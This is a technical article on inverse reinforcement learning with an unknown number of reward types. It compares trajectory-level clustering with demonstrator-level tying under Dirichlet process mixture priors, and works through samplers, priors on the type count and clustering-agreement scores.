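# Clustering trajectories or clustering demonstrators when inferring an unknown number of reward types

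## Inferring reward types from several people's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants, expressed as a reward, from a record of what they did. A reward is a number that scores each outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and a computer learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but economists were already working on a close relative, dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences based on 110 million Google Maps trips.

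The people who made the 110 million trips presumably do not all want the same thing. Some will sit in traffic to save distance, while others will drive further for an easier road. An analyst may suspect that a few distinct reward functions explain such data without knowing how many. Each of these functions is a reward type, and the number of types in use in the data is the type count, K. A statistical model can infer K along with the types themselves, but the analyst must first decide whether the model assigns a type to each recording separately or a single type to each person for everything they did. This choice affects how many types the model infers.

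### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the behaviour as a Markov decision process. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

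For any reward function one can compute Q*(s,a;r), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

Q*(s,a;r) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′;r)

An action with a poor immediate reward can still have a high Q* if it leads somewhere good. Analysts usually assume that the reward is linear in features, which are measurable properties of a state and action:

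r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_D φ_D(s,a)

The analyst chooses the features φ, and the weights w are unknown. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, simulated drivers on a three-lane road with six yes-or-no features: one for a collision, three for the lane and two for the speed. One driver liked the left lane, high speed and no collisions, while another liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. In this kind of model, a reward type is a list of weights, six in the highway example.

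### From a reward to the probability of a trajectory

People do not always take the best action, so the model needs a rule for how often they miss it. The common choice is the softmax likelihood, which gives a trajectory τ the probability

p(τ|r) = ∏ exp(βQ*(s,a;r)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ*(s,a′;r))

where the product runs over the steps of the trajectory and the sum over the actions open to the person at that step. The chances of moving from state to state do not depend on the reward, so the formula can leave them out.

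β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about the reward. When β is large, the person almost always takes the action with the highest Q*. Between two actions whose Q* values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, call β the inverse temperature, while Choi and Kim call it a confidence parameter and write it as η. Economists often use the letter β for the discount factor instead. Doubling every reward weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a modeller has to fix either β or the scale of the reward, or put a prior on one of them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*,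 set β to 0.5.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the softmax form in two ways. The first assumes that the person always takes the best option, but that each option's payoff includes a random shock the observer cannot see. The second assumes that the person earns a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Both predict the same behaviour, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them. Both also use a softened version of Q* that accounts for future shocks or future variety. The formula above differs slightly, because it allows the person to err at this step but values each action as if they will never err again. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use this formula, but they call a parametric rule of this sort "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offer as an alternative a prior on how close to optimal the person is.

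### Why one trajectory leaves the reward ambiguous

Even a policy known in every state does not uniquely determine the reward behind it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is best, and the observed behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards. The softmax likelihood addresses only the first problem, because a constant reward would make all actions equally likely, and purposeful behaviour would then occur only by chance.

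Softmax choice also has an ambiguity of its own. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the actions available in a state. Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The Q* of every action in state s then falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so behaviour does not change. For a closely related softmax model, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if people act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. A short list of features also helps, because most of these altered rewards will not be linear in those features.

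One trajectory shows only a few choices in a few states, so it leaves the reward much less certain than unlimited data would. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a five-by-five grid with some puddles and a single path from start to goal that goes around them. The reward that makes this path most probable puts the highest weight on the goal and a lower weight on puddles than on dry ground. But the path is also one of many shortest routes to the goal, so the walker may not have cared about puddles at all. A second walk, in which the shortest route ran through a puddle, would help to show whether the walker was avoiding them.

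When an analyst sorts trajectories into types, the evidence comes only from steps where the types' rewards predict different choices, however many other steps a trajectory has. Suppose two types differ only in how much they mind puddles. A walk that never comes near a puddle has almost the same probability under both types, so it does little to tell them apart. If one type gives the observed action a probability of 73% and the other gives it 50% at each of ten steps, those steps together favour the first type by about 45 to 1.

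### An unknown number of types

A mixture model assumes that each item in the data belongs to one of K groups and that each group has its own parameters, which here are the weights of a reward type. In a finite mixture, the analyst must fix K beforehand. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) describes the alternative of assuming an unlimited number of groups, only a few of which appear in any finite dataset, and using the data to help infer how many do.

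This is based on the Dirichlet process, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves probability distributions. Its parameters are a base distribution H and a positive number α, called the concentration parameter. H describes what a single reward type is likely to look like before any data arrive; Choi and Kim use independent normal distributions over the weights, among other choices. In *Dirichlet Process*, Teh defines a random distribution G as following a Dirichlet process if, for every division of the space into finitely many regions A₁, …, A_R, the probabilities G(A₁), …, G(A_R) follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αH(A₁), …, αH(A_R). The process is useful for clustering because G is always discrete, even when H is smooth. Several items that draw their reward from G will therefore often draw exactly the same one, and those items form a type.

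The resulting grouping follows the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers represent items and enter a restaurant with unlimited tables, which represent types. The nth customer sits at each occupied table with probability equal to the number of customers already there divided by (n − 1 + α), and at a new table with probability α/(n − 1 + α).

Take five items and α = 1. Item 1 opens a table with certainty. Item 2 joins it with probability 1/2. Item 3 opens a second table with probability 1/3. Item 4 goes to the first table, where two already sit, with probability 2/4, and item 5 joins item 3 with probability 1/5. The grouping {1,2,4} and {3,5} thus has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/60. Gershman and Blei derive a formula that gives the same answer in one step. For n items in K groups of sizes n₁, …, n_K,

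P(grouping) = αᴷ ∏ₖ (nₖ − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)]

which here is 2! × 1! / 120. Only the number and sizes of the groups appear in it, so the order of arrival makes no difference. Raising α moves probability from a few large groups towards many small ones:

| Grouping of five items | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0.200 | 0.029 |
| {1,2,4} and {3,5} | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Five groups of one | 0.008 | 0.096 |

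These are the probabilities before observing the behaviour. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the softmax likelihood then raises the probability of groupings in which a single reward explains each group's behaviour well, and lowers the rest. When trajectories are short or uninformative, the likelihood differs less between groupings, so the posterior depends more on the prior.

### One dataset, two places for the label

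The seating rule does not specify what counts as an item. If N people, called demonstrators in the literature, each supply m trajectories of T steps, the data contain N × m trajectories and N × m × T recorded choices. The trajectories can be arranged in a grid with one row per person and m columns.

Trajectory-level clustering assigns a type label to each trajectory, so N people with m trajectories each have N × m labels, and one person's trajectories may belong to several types. Demonstrator-level clustering, or tying, assigns one label to each person, so there are N labels and all of a person's trajectories must share a reward. Choi and Kim's highway data has three drivers with three 40-step trajectories each, which gives nine labels with trajectory-level clustering and three with tying. Labels can also attach to segments within a trajectory if the reward may change partway through a recording.

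Early work assigned rewards or cluster labels to individual trajectories. In 2011, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave each demonstration its own reward function and linked these functions only through a shared prior. One demonstration could therefore improve the estimate for another, but the method formed no groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did group trajectories that year, but the analyst had to set the maximum number of groups. They motivated labelling trips rather than drivers with the example of a driver who wants to reach the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. In 2012, Choi and Kim removed the need to set the number by using a Dirichlet process mixture, fitted with a sampler. On the highway data, which had three true types, their method found between 3.1 and 3.3 on average. They assumed that nobody knows which agent produced which trajectory, which makes it impossible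 to tie all of an agent's trajectories to one type.

In another of their experiments the names were in fact on record. Four people with different styles each played the video game *Mario Bros* three times, and the model, which did not use the names, assigned these types:

| Player | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin collector | 1 | 2 | 2 |
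| Enemy killer | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Speedy player | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### Scoring agreement between two clusterings

To say how well these labels match the players one needs a score that ignores what the types are called. The usual one is the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two clusterings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. *Constant-Modulus Optimization for Quadratic K-Medoids Graph Clustering* (2026) points out that the two clusterings need not have the same number of groups, which is essential when K is itself in question. In the form that *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (2026) gives, let S be the number of pairs that both clusterings keep together, A and B the numbers that each keeps together on its own account, and M the number of pairs in all. Then

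ARI = (S − AB/M) / (½(A + B) − AB/M)

AB/M is the expected value of S when the items are shuffled at random and the group sizes stay fixed. Identical clusterings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

The twelve *Mario* trajectories make 66 pairs. Grouping by player puts 12 pairs together, grouping by inferred type puts 11 together, and 8 pairs are together in both. The expected overlap by chance is 12 × 11/66 = 2 pairs, so the adjusted Rand index is (8 − 2)/(11.5 − 2), or 0.63. Without the correction for chance, the two clusterings agree on 59 of the 66 pairs, or 89%, but this overstates their similarity because most pairs are apart in both. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the labels that Choi and Kim obtained from the earlier method with a limit of four clusters. Such comparisons are safest within one dataset. *A close-up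 comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand* (2019) warns that 0.82 on one pair of clusterings need not mean closer agreement than 0.73 on another, since the chance baseline can differ.

The score also depends on which labels we treat as the truth. Players' names are the right labels only if each player had a single reward throughout. If the enemy killer did want something different in the third game, the index wrongly counts type 4 as an error. A tied clustering that gave each player a separate type would score 1 here whatever the players wanted, because scoring against names also assumes that each player has one reward. In a simulation, the analyst can score against the true reward behind every trajectory, but with real people the name is usually the only label available.

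## The two models and how each is fitted

The two models differ in one step of the process that they assume produced the data. Both begin by drawing a distribution G over reward functions from a Dirichlet process, written DP(α, H). They differ in whether each trajectory or each person then draws a reward from G. Writing τᵢⱼ for person i's jth trajectory:

| | Trajectory-level clustering | Tying |
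|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | G ~ DP(α, H) | G ~ DP(α, H) |
| Reward | rᵢⱼ ~ G, once per trajectory | rᵢ ~ G, once per person |
| Behaviour | τᵢⱼ follows the softmax likelihood with reward rᵢⱼ | τᵢⱼ follows the softmax likelihood with reward rᵢ |

A label c records which of the distinct rewards r₁, …, r_K was drawn for each item. Fitting either model means inferring the labels, the rewards and K from the trajectories. Both models assume that the reward stays fixed within a trajectory.

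### Choi and Kim's sampler for trajectory labels

With trajectory-level clustering, the posterior probability of a set of labels and rewards is

P(c, r₁, …, r_K | data) ∝ P(c|α) ∏ₖ [H(rₖ) ∏ p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ)]

where P(c|α) is the restaurant-process probability of the grouping and the inner product runs over the trajectories labelled k. Nobody can evaluate this for every possibility. The nine trajectories in the highway data alone allow 21,147 groupings, each with its own continuum of rewards. Choi and Kim therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes and accepts or refuses each one so that, in the long run, the chain visits every combination in proportion to its posterior probability. One sweep goes as follows.

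1. **Propose a label.** Take one trajectory out of its type and reseat it by the restaurant process as if it were the last to arrive, without looking at its behaviour. The size of type k, written nₖ, counts only the other trajectories.
2. **Draw a reward if the label is new.** The new type's reward r* comes straight from H. If the label already exists, r* is that type's current reward.
3. **Accept or refuse.** Move the trajectory with probability min{1, p(τ|r*)/p(τ|r)}, where r is the reward of the type it would leave. Otherwise it stays. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every trajectory.
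4. **Update each reward.** For each type, propose r* = r + (δ²/2)∇log f(r) + δε, where δ is a step size, ε is standard normal noise, and f(r) is H(r) times the likelihoods of all the trajectories in the type. Accept with probability min{1, f(r*)g(r*→r) / f(r)g(r→r*)}, where g(x→y) is the density of proposing y from x.

Suppose α = 1 and eight of the nine highway trajectories are divided into types of three, three and two. The sampler proposes assigning the ninth to one of these types with probabilities 1/3, 1/3 and 2/9, respectively, or to a new type with probability 1/9. If the trajectory is a tenth as probable under the proposed reward as under its current one, the sampler accepts the move with probability 1/10.

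The group sizes and α do not appear in step 3 because they cancel. The general rule for such samplers multiplies the ratio of posterior probabilities by the ratio of the probabilities of proposing the reverse and forward moves. Here the proposal is drawn from the prior, so the prior terms in the two ratios cancel and only the likelihoods remain.

Step 2 uses a fresh draw because no formula exists for averaging over all the rewards a new type might have. Simpler mixtures allow this averaging, so they can score a new type exactly, but here Q* depends on the reward through a maximisation over future actions. Neal (1998) developed this kind of label update for cases where the averaging is impossible, along with an alternative that uses auxiliary parameters.

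The gradient in step 4 points towards rewards that explain the type's trajectories better, so the chain wastes fewer proposals than if it stepped in random directions. The sampler also never has to solve a whole inverse problem before moving on. Choi and Kim give this as the main reason their sampler converged much faster than the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues on a small grid world with ten trajectories per reward function.

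Later versions often replace steps 1 to 3 with a single draw that already accounts for the behaviour. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, assign a trajectory to type k with probability proportional to nₖ p(τ|rₖ), and to a new type with probability proportional to α p(τ|r_new), where r_new is a fresh draw. This avoids proposals that have little chance of being accepted, but it requires computing a likelihood under every type and drawing a fresh reward for every trajectory. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried both kinds of update with neural-network rewards, and adopted the accept-or-refuse step as their second algorithm because the full calculation can be slow.

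None of this depends on the subscript i, so shuffling the names attached to the trajectories would not change the posterior. This is expected, because the model assumes no knowledge of who produced which trajectory.

### Moving the label to the person

To tie, replace the m labels cᵢ₁, …, cᵢₘ with a single label cᵢ. The restaurant process now seats N people, and a person's behaviour is the whole set of their trajectories. Given the reward, the trajectories are independent, so the likelihood of that set is a product:

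p(τᵢ₁, …, τᵢₘ|rₖ) = ∏ⱼ p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ)

Let Nₖ be the number of other people in type k. The probability that person i belongs to each type, given everyone else's labels and the rewards, is then

P(cᵢ = k) ∝ Nₖ ∏ⱼ p(τᵢⱼ|rₖ) for an existing type

P(cᵢ = new) ∝ α ∏ⱼ p(τᵢⱼ|r_new) for a new one

Choi and Kim's steps carry over with little change. The sampler removes a person instead of a trajectory, proposes a label using counts of people, and accepts the proposal with probability min{1, ∏ⱼ p(τᵢⱼ|r*)/p(τᵢⱼ|r)}. Step 4 is unchanged because f(r) is still the product over every trajectory in the type. If the two models produce the same grouping, they fit the same rewards.

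The product combines evidence that is weak in any one trajectory. If each of a driver's three trips favours type 1 over type 2 by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 27 to 1. If the third trip instead favours type 2 by 2 to 1, the three trips together still favour type 1 by 4.5 to 1, and assigning the driver to type 1 also assigns the third trip to it. A trajectory-level model could assign that trip to a different type, as it did with some of the *Mario Bros* games.

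Other fields already use this person-level update. Krueger, Vij and Rashidi (2018), in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice*, give each motorist one label and multiply the probabilities of all the routes that the motorist chose. They say it is standard in their field to assume that choices are independent given the label. Each choice is one-off, so their softmax uses the utility of each route, whereas an inverse reinforcement learning model would use βQ*. Replacing that utility with βQ* gives the tied model above. They fit their model by optimisation and cap the number of types high enough that most stay empty. Ecologists have done something similar with wild animals that they catch, mark and catch again. In *Modelling latent individual heterogeneity in mark-recapture data with Dirichlet process priors* (2015), the prior chance that an animal joins a cluster is proportional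 to the number of animals in it, however many times researchers caught each one.

### When the models coincide, and tying as a constraint

If every person supplies one trajectory, the two models are the same. The product over j has one factor, there are N labels either way, and Nₖ = nₖ because each cluster has as many people as trajectories. The choice of unit therefore matters only for people with at least two trajectories.

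With more trajectories, tying works as a hard constraint that all of one person's trajectories must share a label. Start from the trajectory-level model and strike out every grouping that separates two trajectories by the same person. For three drivers with three trips each, this leaves 5 of the 21,147 groupings, and each of the five has the same likelihood as in the tied model. (Softer versions penalise separation without forbidding it.)

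The prior, however, is easy to get wrong in code. With two people, three trajectories each and α = 1, the second person joins the first person's type with probability 1/2 under the tied model. Suppose the code instead keeps the trajectory-level prior and only forbids splitting a person's trajectories between types. By the formula for the probability of a grouping, one type of six trajectories then has weight α × 5! = 120, and two types of three have weight α² × 2! × 2! = 4, so the two people share a type with probability 120/124, or 97%. With ten trajectories each, the odds in favour of sharing are 923,780 to 1.

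The restaurant process favours large clusters, and the constraint makes all of a demonstrator's trajectories join a cluster together. The tied model therefore needs both the constraint and cluster sizes counted in people rather than trajectories. An analyst who adds only the constraint to trajectory-level software would push the model hard towards too few types.

### The person-level method with a fixed number of types

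In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) assume that the analyst knows who produced each trajectory, and they assign all of a person's trajectories to the same reward type. The analyst must set the number of types, K, in advance. Their algorithm is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the parameters.

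In the first half of each round, the algorithm computes the probability zᵢₖ that person i belongs to type k:

zᵢₖ = ρₖ p(Dᵢ|wₖ) / Σₕ ρₕ p(Dᵢ|wₕ)

Here Dᵢ is the set of all person i's trajectories, wₖ is the list of reward weights for type k, and ρₖ is the current estimate of the share of people in that type. In the second half, the algorithm sets ρₖ to the average of zᵢₖ over people and refits each wₖ to everyone's data, weighting person i's trajectories by zᵢₖ. The model assumes that each person has one type, so zᵢ₁ = 0.8 means an estimated 80% probability that person i is type 1, not that the person follows type 1 on 80% of occasions.

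Ramponi and colleagues compute p(Dᵢ|w) from the gradient of the total reward, not from the softmax likelihood. Their method first fits a policy to each person's behaviour by imitation. If that policy is the best one for reward w, no small change to its parameters can raise the total reward, so the gradient with respect to those parameters is zero. With a reward that is linear in features, this gradient is a matrix multiplied by w, and the trajectories provide a noisy estimate of the matrix. The likelihood is high if an adjustment that is small relative to the noise in the estimate would make the gradient zero. The method doesn't need a model of the environment or Q*, which makes it practical for data such as the Twitter records they used.

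The noise shrinks as a person supplies more trajectories, so the refitting step weights person i by zᵢₖ times their number of trajectories. In the fitted reward, someone with 100 trajectories has ten times the weight of someone with 10, even though both count once in ρₖ.

Small changes would make this nonparametric. Replacing ρₖ with the restaurant-process count Nₖ and adding a term for a new type turns the assignment formula into the tied update derived above. Ramponi and colleagues left a nonparametric extension to future work.

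A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no inverse reinforcement learning method that both ties each person's trajectories together and infers the number of types, although one may exist elsewhere. The nonparametric methods it found keep one label per trajectory. They include *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017), *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), and the samplers of Bighashdel and colleagues and of Katupilla and Lakshminath. The first of these gives each trajectory a probability of belonging to each type. The nonparametric work covered in a review, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), also clusters demonstrations.

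A paper's terminology can hide which model it uses. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "expert types" but labels each demonstration separately. Even when researchers know which demonstrator produced each trajectory, they do not always require a demonstrator's trajectories to share a label. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) analyse 140 autumn migrations by 79 tagged white storks and label each migration separately, so a bird may change type from one year to the next. They choose the number of types by comparing fits, with a penalty for complexity.

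Tied models exist for neighbouring problems. In economics, *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) draws each market's type once from a finite number of types and holds it fixed for the whole record. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) assigns whole users to clusters while learning a reward for each cluster, but it learns from users' stated preferences between behaviours rather than from demonstrations. The parts of a tied nonparametric method are therefore all available, but an analyst who wants one will probably have to assemble it, and cannot rely on published benchmarks of how well it recovers the number of types.

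### Unequal numbers of trajectories

Real datasets rarely contain the same number of trajectories for everyone. Suppose one courier supplies 30 trips, all of type A, and ten other drivers supply one trip each, all of type B. With α = 1, the restaurant process gives these probabilities for the next item before anyone observes its behaviour:

| Next item | Type A | Type B | New type |
|---|---|---|---|
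| A trajectory, under trajectory-level clustering | 73% | 24% | 2% |
| A new person, under tying | 8% | 83% | 8% |

Both rows are correct. Trajectory-level clustering estimates each type's share of trips, which suits a planner forecasting traffic. Tying estimates each type's share of drivers, which suits someone designing a product for those drivers. It is a mistake to read one share as the other, for instance by reporting that 73% of drivers are of type A.

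The models also make different predictions about the courier's next trip. Under tying, the 31st trip is certain to be type A, given the labels. Trajectory-level clustering gives it a 73% probability of being type A, the same as for anyone else's next trip, because it ignores the names. The courier's 30 consistent trips therefore raise the probability equally for everyone, which seems a serious drawback when the names are available.

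People with many trajectories can still dominate the fitted reward under tying, because f(r) contains one factor for every trajectory. This weighting is right if everyone in a type has the same reward, but if their rewards are only roughly alike, the fitted reward will mostly describe the people who supplied the most trajectories.

### Mixing and cost

A tied move shifts all m of a person's trajectories at once. Suppose a new reward drawn from H explains each of a person's trajectories a tenth as well as their current type does. A trajectory-level sampler accepts the new type one time in ten for each trajectory, while a tied sampler accepts it one time in a thousand for a person with three trajectories and one time in ten billion for a person with ten. Random draws from H seldom fit well, so a tied chain that starts with too few types may take very long to add another, even when the posterior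 favours it. Neal's auxiliary parameters help by providing several new candidates at every update. The mark-recapture model uses them for each animal, splitting the weight α equally among the candidates.

Trajectory-level chains, by contrast, need m separate moves to change a person's type, one for each trajectory. Until the last move, the person's trajectories are split between types, so a short run can leave people half moved. Neither sampler can move many people together. Jain and Neal (2004), in *A Split-Merge Markov Chain Monte Carlo Procedure for the Dirichlet Process Mixture*, note that samplers of this kind can become trapped in an inappropriate clustering, and propose moves that split or merge whole groups in one step. These moves should help whether the model clusters trajectories or demonstrators, and they seem nearly essential for tied models once m is large.

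Poor mixing can produce the wrong number of types, which may be mistaken for a finding about people. Katupilla and Lakshminath simulated two true types with ten trajectories each. With α = 5, a run of 300 sweeps ended with three types and an adjusted Rand index of 0.46, while the main run of 500 sweeps ended with the correct two types and an index of 1. When they spread the work over 16 processors, the software did not match identical types across processors and counted 16 to 18 types.

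How much computation tying saves depends on how the labels are updated. The slow step is planning, which means computing Q* for a new reward. In Choi and Kim's sampler, an item needs planning only when it receives a proposal to open a new type, which happens on average nα/(n − 1 + α) times per sweep for n items. For α = 5, that is 4.9 times with 200 trajectories and 4.2 times with the 20 people who produced them, so tying saves almost no planning. Katupilla and Lakshminath's update tries a new reward for every item, so tying would cut the number of planning problems per sweep from 200 to 20. With either update, the sampler must still read every step of every trajectory, and tying doesn't change the computation needed to update the rewards for a given K.

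### Missing and shared identities

Tying requires knowing who produced each trajectory, which many datasets do not record. Traffic cameras and anonymised trip records, for example, yield trajectories without names. Rajasekaran and colleagues point out that urban planners may pool data from many users because one traveller's routes over a week are too few to analyse.

Shared names are more dangerous because the software will run without reporting an error. A family may use one car or one account, and tying then forces the parents and a teenage driver into a single type. An identifier should count as a person only if there is good reason to think that only one person uses it. The reverse error, in which one person appears under two names, perhaps after changing phones, does less damage. The model loses the link between the two parts of that person's record but does not mix them with anyone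 else's.

If only some of the names are missing, the analyst can require each named person's trajectories to share a type and treat each unnamed trajectory as a separate person. This keeps all the data, but Nₖ then includes some people several times, so a type that is common among the unnamed trajectories will look more common among people than it is.

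## How the choice changes the expected number of types

With the same α, the prior expected number of types is higher when clustering trajectories than when tying each demonstrator's trajectories to one type, because each additional item in the Chinese restaurant process can start a new type.

### Counting the chances to open a type

The ith item opens a new type with probability α/(α + i − 1), however the earlier items are arranged. The expected type count is the sum of these probabilities, a formula that Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) give in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*:

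E[K] = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ α/(α + i − 1)

The tied model clusters people, so n = N. The trajectory-level model clusters trajectories, so n = Nm. With 20 people, ten trajectories each and α = 1, the expected number of types under the tied model is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. Under the trajectory-level model, the sum continues to 1/200 and is about 5.9. The standard deviations are 1.4 and 2.1, so the two priors overlap considerably.

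The sum grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n, and with a reasonable number of people the gap between the models is close to α ln m. If the same 20 people supply 100 trajectories each, the expected trajectory-level count rises to 8.2, while the tied count stays at 3.6. This growth makes sense if people keep taking up new rewards, but it is hard to defend if the question is how many kinds of people there are, because that number should not depend on how long they were recorded.

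### The chance that one person keeps to one type

The trajectory-level prior also implies something about each individual. One person's trajectories may be scattered through the dataset, but the order of arrival makes no difference, so we can seat them first. The second trajectory joins the first with probability 1/(α + 1), the third joins both with probability 2/(α + 2), and so on. The probability that all m share a type is

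P(all m share a type) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵐ⁻¹ i/(α + i)

At α = 1 this probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (m − 1)/m, which simplifies to 1/m. The chance that all of a person's trajectories share one type is therefore 1/3 with three trajectories and 1/10 with ten. Among 20 people with ten trajectories each, we should expect only two to have a single type. The expected-count formula with n = 10 gives 2.9 types for a single person.

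All these are prior probabilities, and the behaviour can overturn them if it is informative enough. But they are a strange starting point for anyone who believes that most people want roughly the same thing from one day to the next. (They also give a baseline for checking how many people a fitted model has split.)

### Why a smaller α does not replace tying

An analyst who thinks an expected count of 5.9 types is too high can lower α. With 200 trajectories, α = 0.5 gives an expected count of 3.6, the same as the tied model at α = 1. But the chance that one person's ten trajectories all share a type rises only to 0.28, so about 14 of the 20 people would still have trajectories assigned to more than one type.

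| Model | Expected types in all | Expected types for one person | Chance that one person's ten trajectories share a type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level, α = 1 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.10 |
| Trajectory-level, α = 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.28 |
| Trajectory-level, α = 0.038 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| Tying, α = 1 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the chance to 90% requires lowering α to about 0.038. The prior probability that all 200 trajectories belong to one type is then 80%, so the prior weighs heavily against the differences between people that the analyst set out to find.

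Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, note that any two items share a cluster with prior probability 1/(α + 1). In the trajectory-level model, this probability is the same for two trips by one driver as for two trips by different drivers, so lowering α to make one kind of pair more likely to match does the same to the other. Under tying, two trips by one driver always match, and α affects only pairs of trips by different drivers.

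Recalibration still helps when comparing the two models on one dataset. If both use α = 1, part of any difference in the inferred type count may come from the gap between their prior expected counts, 3.6 and 5.9. Using α = 0.5 for the trajectory-level model removes that part.

### With α fixed, more data need not settle the count

Even a large dataset does not make the prior irrelevant to the inferred number of types. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison prove that when a Dirichlet process mixture with fixed α is fitted to data from a finite mixture, the posterior probability of the true number of components does not converge to 1 as the dataset grows. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), they apply such a model to draws from one normal distribution and show that the posterior probability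 of a single cluster goes to 0.

The proof has two conditions, which *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) sets out separately. The first concerns only how the prior groups items, and the Dirichlet process meets it whatever the items are. The second concerns the data, and Miller and Harrison show that it always holds when there are finitely many possible observations. If states and actions are finite in number, so are the possible trajectories of a fixed length and the possible sets of m trajectories from one person. The result therefore applies whether we cluster trajectories or demonstrators.

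The cause is small extra clusters. Suppose there is really only one type. Compare the grouping that keeps all n items together with the n groupings that leave one item on its own. By the formula for the probability of a grouping, the prior odds of one item being alone are

nα²(n − 2)! / α(n − 1)! = αn/(n − 1)

The prior odds that some one item has a type of its own, rather than all items sharing one type, are about α whether there are 20 items or 20 million. Observing the items' behaviour does not reliably lower these odds. Let p(x|r) be the probability of an item's behaviour x under the true reward r, and h(x) its probability under a fresh reward drawn from H. Moving the item to its own type multiplies the likelihood by about h(x)/p(x|r). The average of this ratio over behaviour generated by r is Σ p(x|r) × h(x)/p(x|r) = Σ h(x) = 1. So with enough items, the posterior odds also settle near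 α.

The number of items needed depends on the unit. For a short, uninformative trajectory, the ratio is always close to 1, so the odds approach α quickly. For a person's whole record, the ratio is usually tiny and very rarely enormous, so the average over 20 or even 200 people will normally be well below 1. A tied model should therefore show fewer spare types in practice, although the theorem also holds for it.

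How the dataset grows also matters. New people add items to both models, but new trajectories from the same people add items only to the trajectory-level model. Under tying, those trajectories lengthen the N existing records, and the theorem no longer applies because N is fixed. Long enough records should then separate people whose rewards lead to different behaviour and group those whose rewards match, as long as each person has one reward and the softmax model is correct.

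*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that when α is fixed and large enough, the posterior number of clusters keeps growing in proportion to log n, so the overcount gets steadily worse. But with k true components, the share of items outside the k main clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so the clustering ends up nearly right. The proofs cover location families, in which the components are shifted copies of one distribution. Reward types do not form such a family, so the result is only suggestive for them.

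In simulations and gene expression data with realistic sample sizes, Chaumeny and colleagues found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimate the number of clusters only to a limited degree, and that a good summary of the sampler's output may correct the overestimate. One such summary is the single clustering that differs least, on average, from the sampled clusterings in which pairs of items it groups together. This should help with spare types, because the item alone in its type tends to change from one sweep to the next. Whether the model clusters trajectories or demonstrators, reporting this summary with the size of each type is safer than reporting the raw average of K.

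### Letting the data choose α

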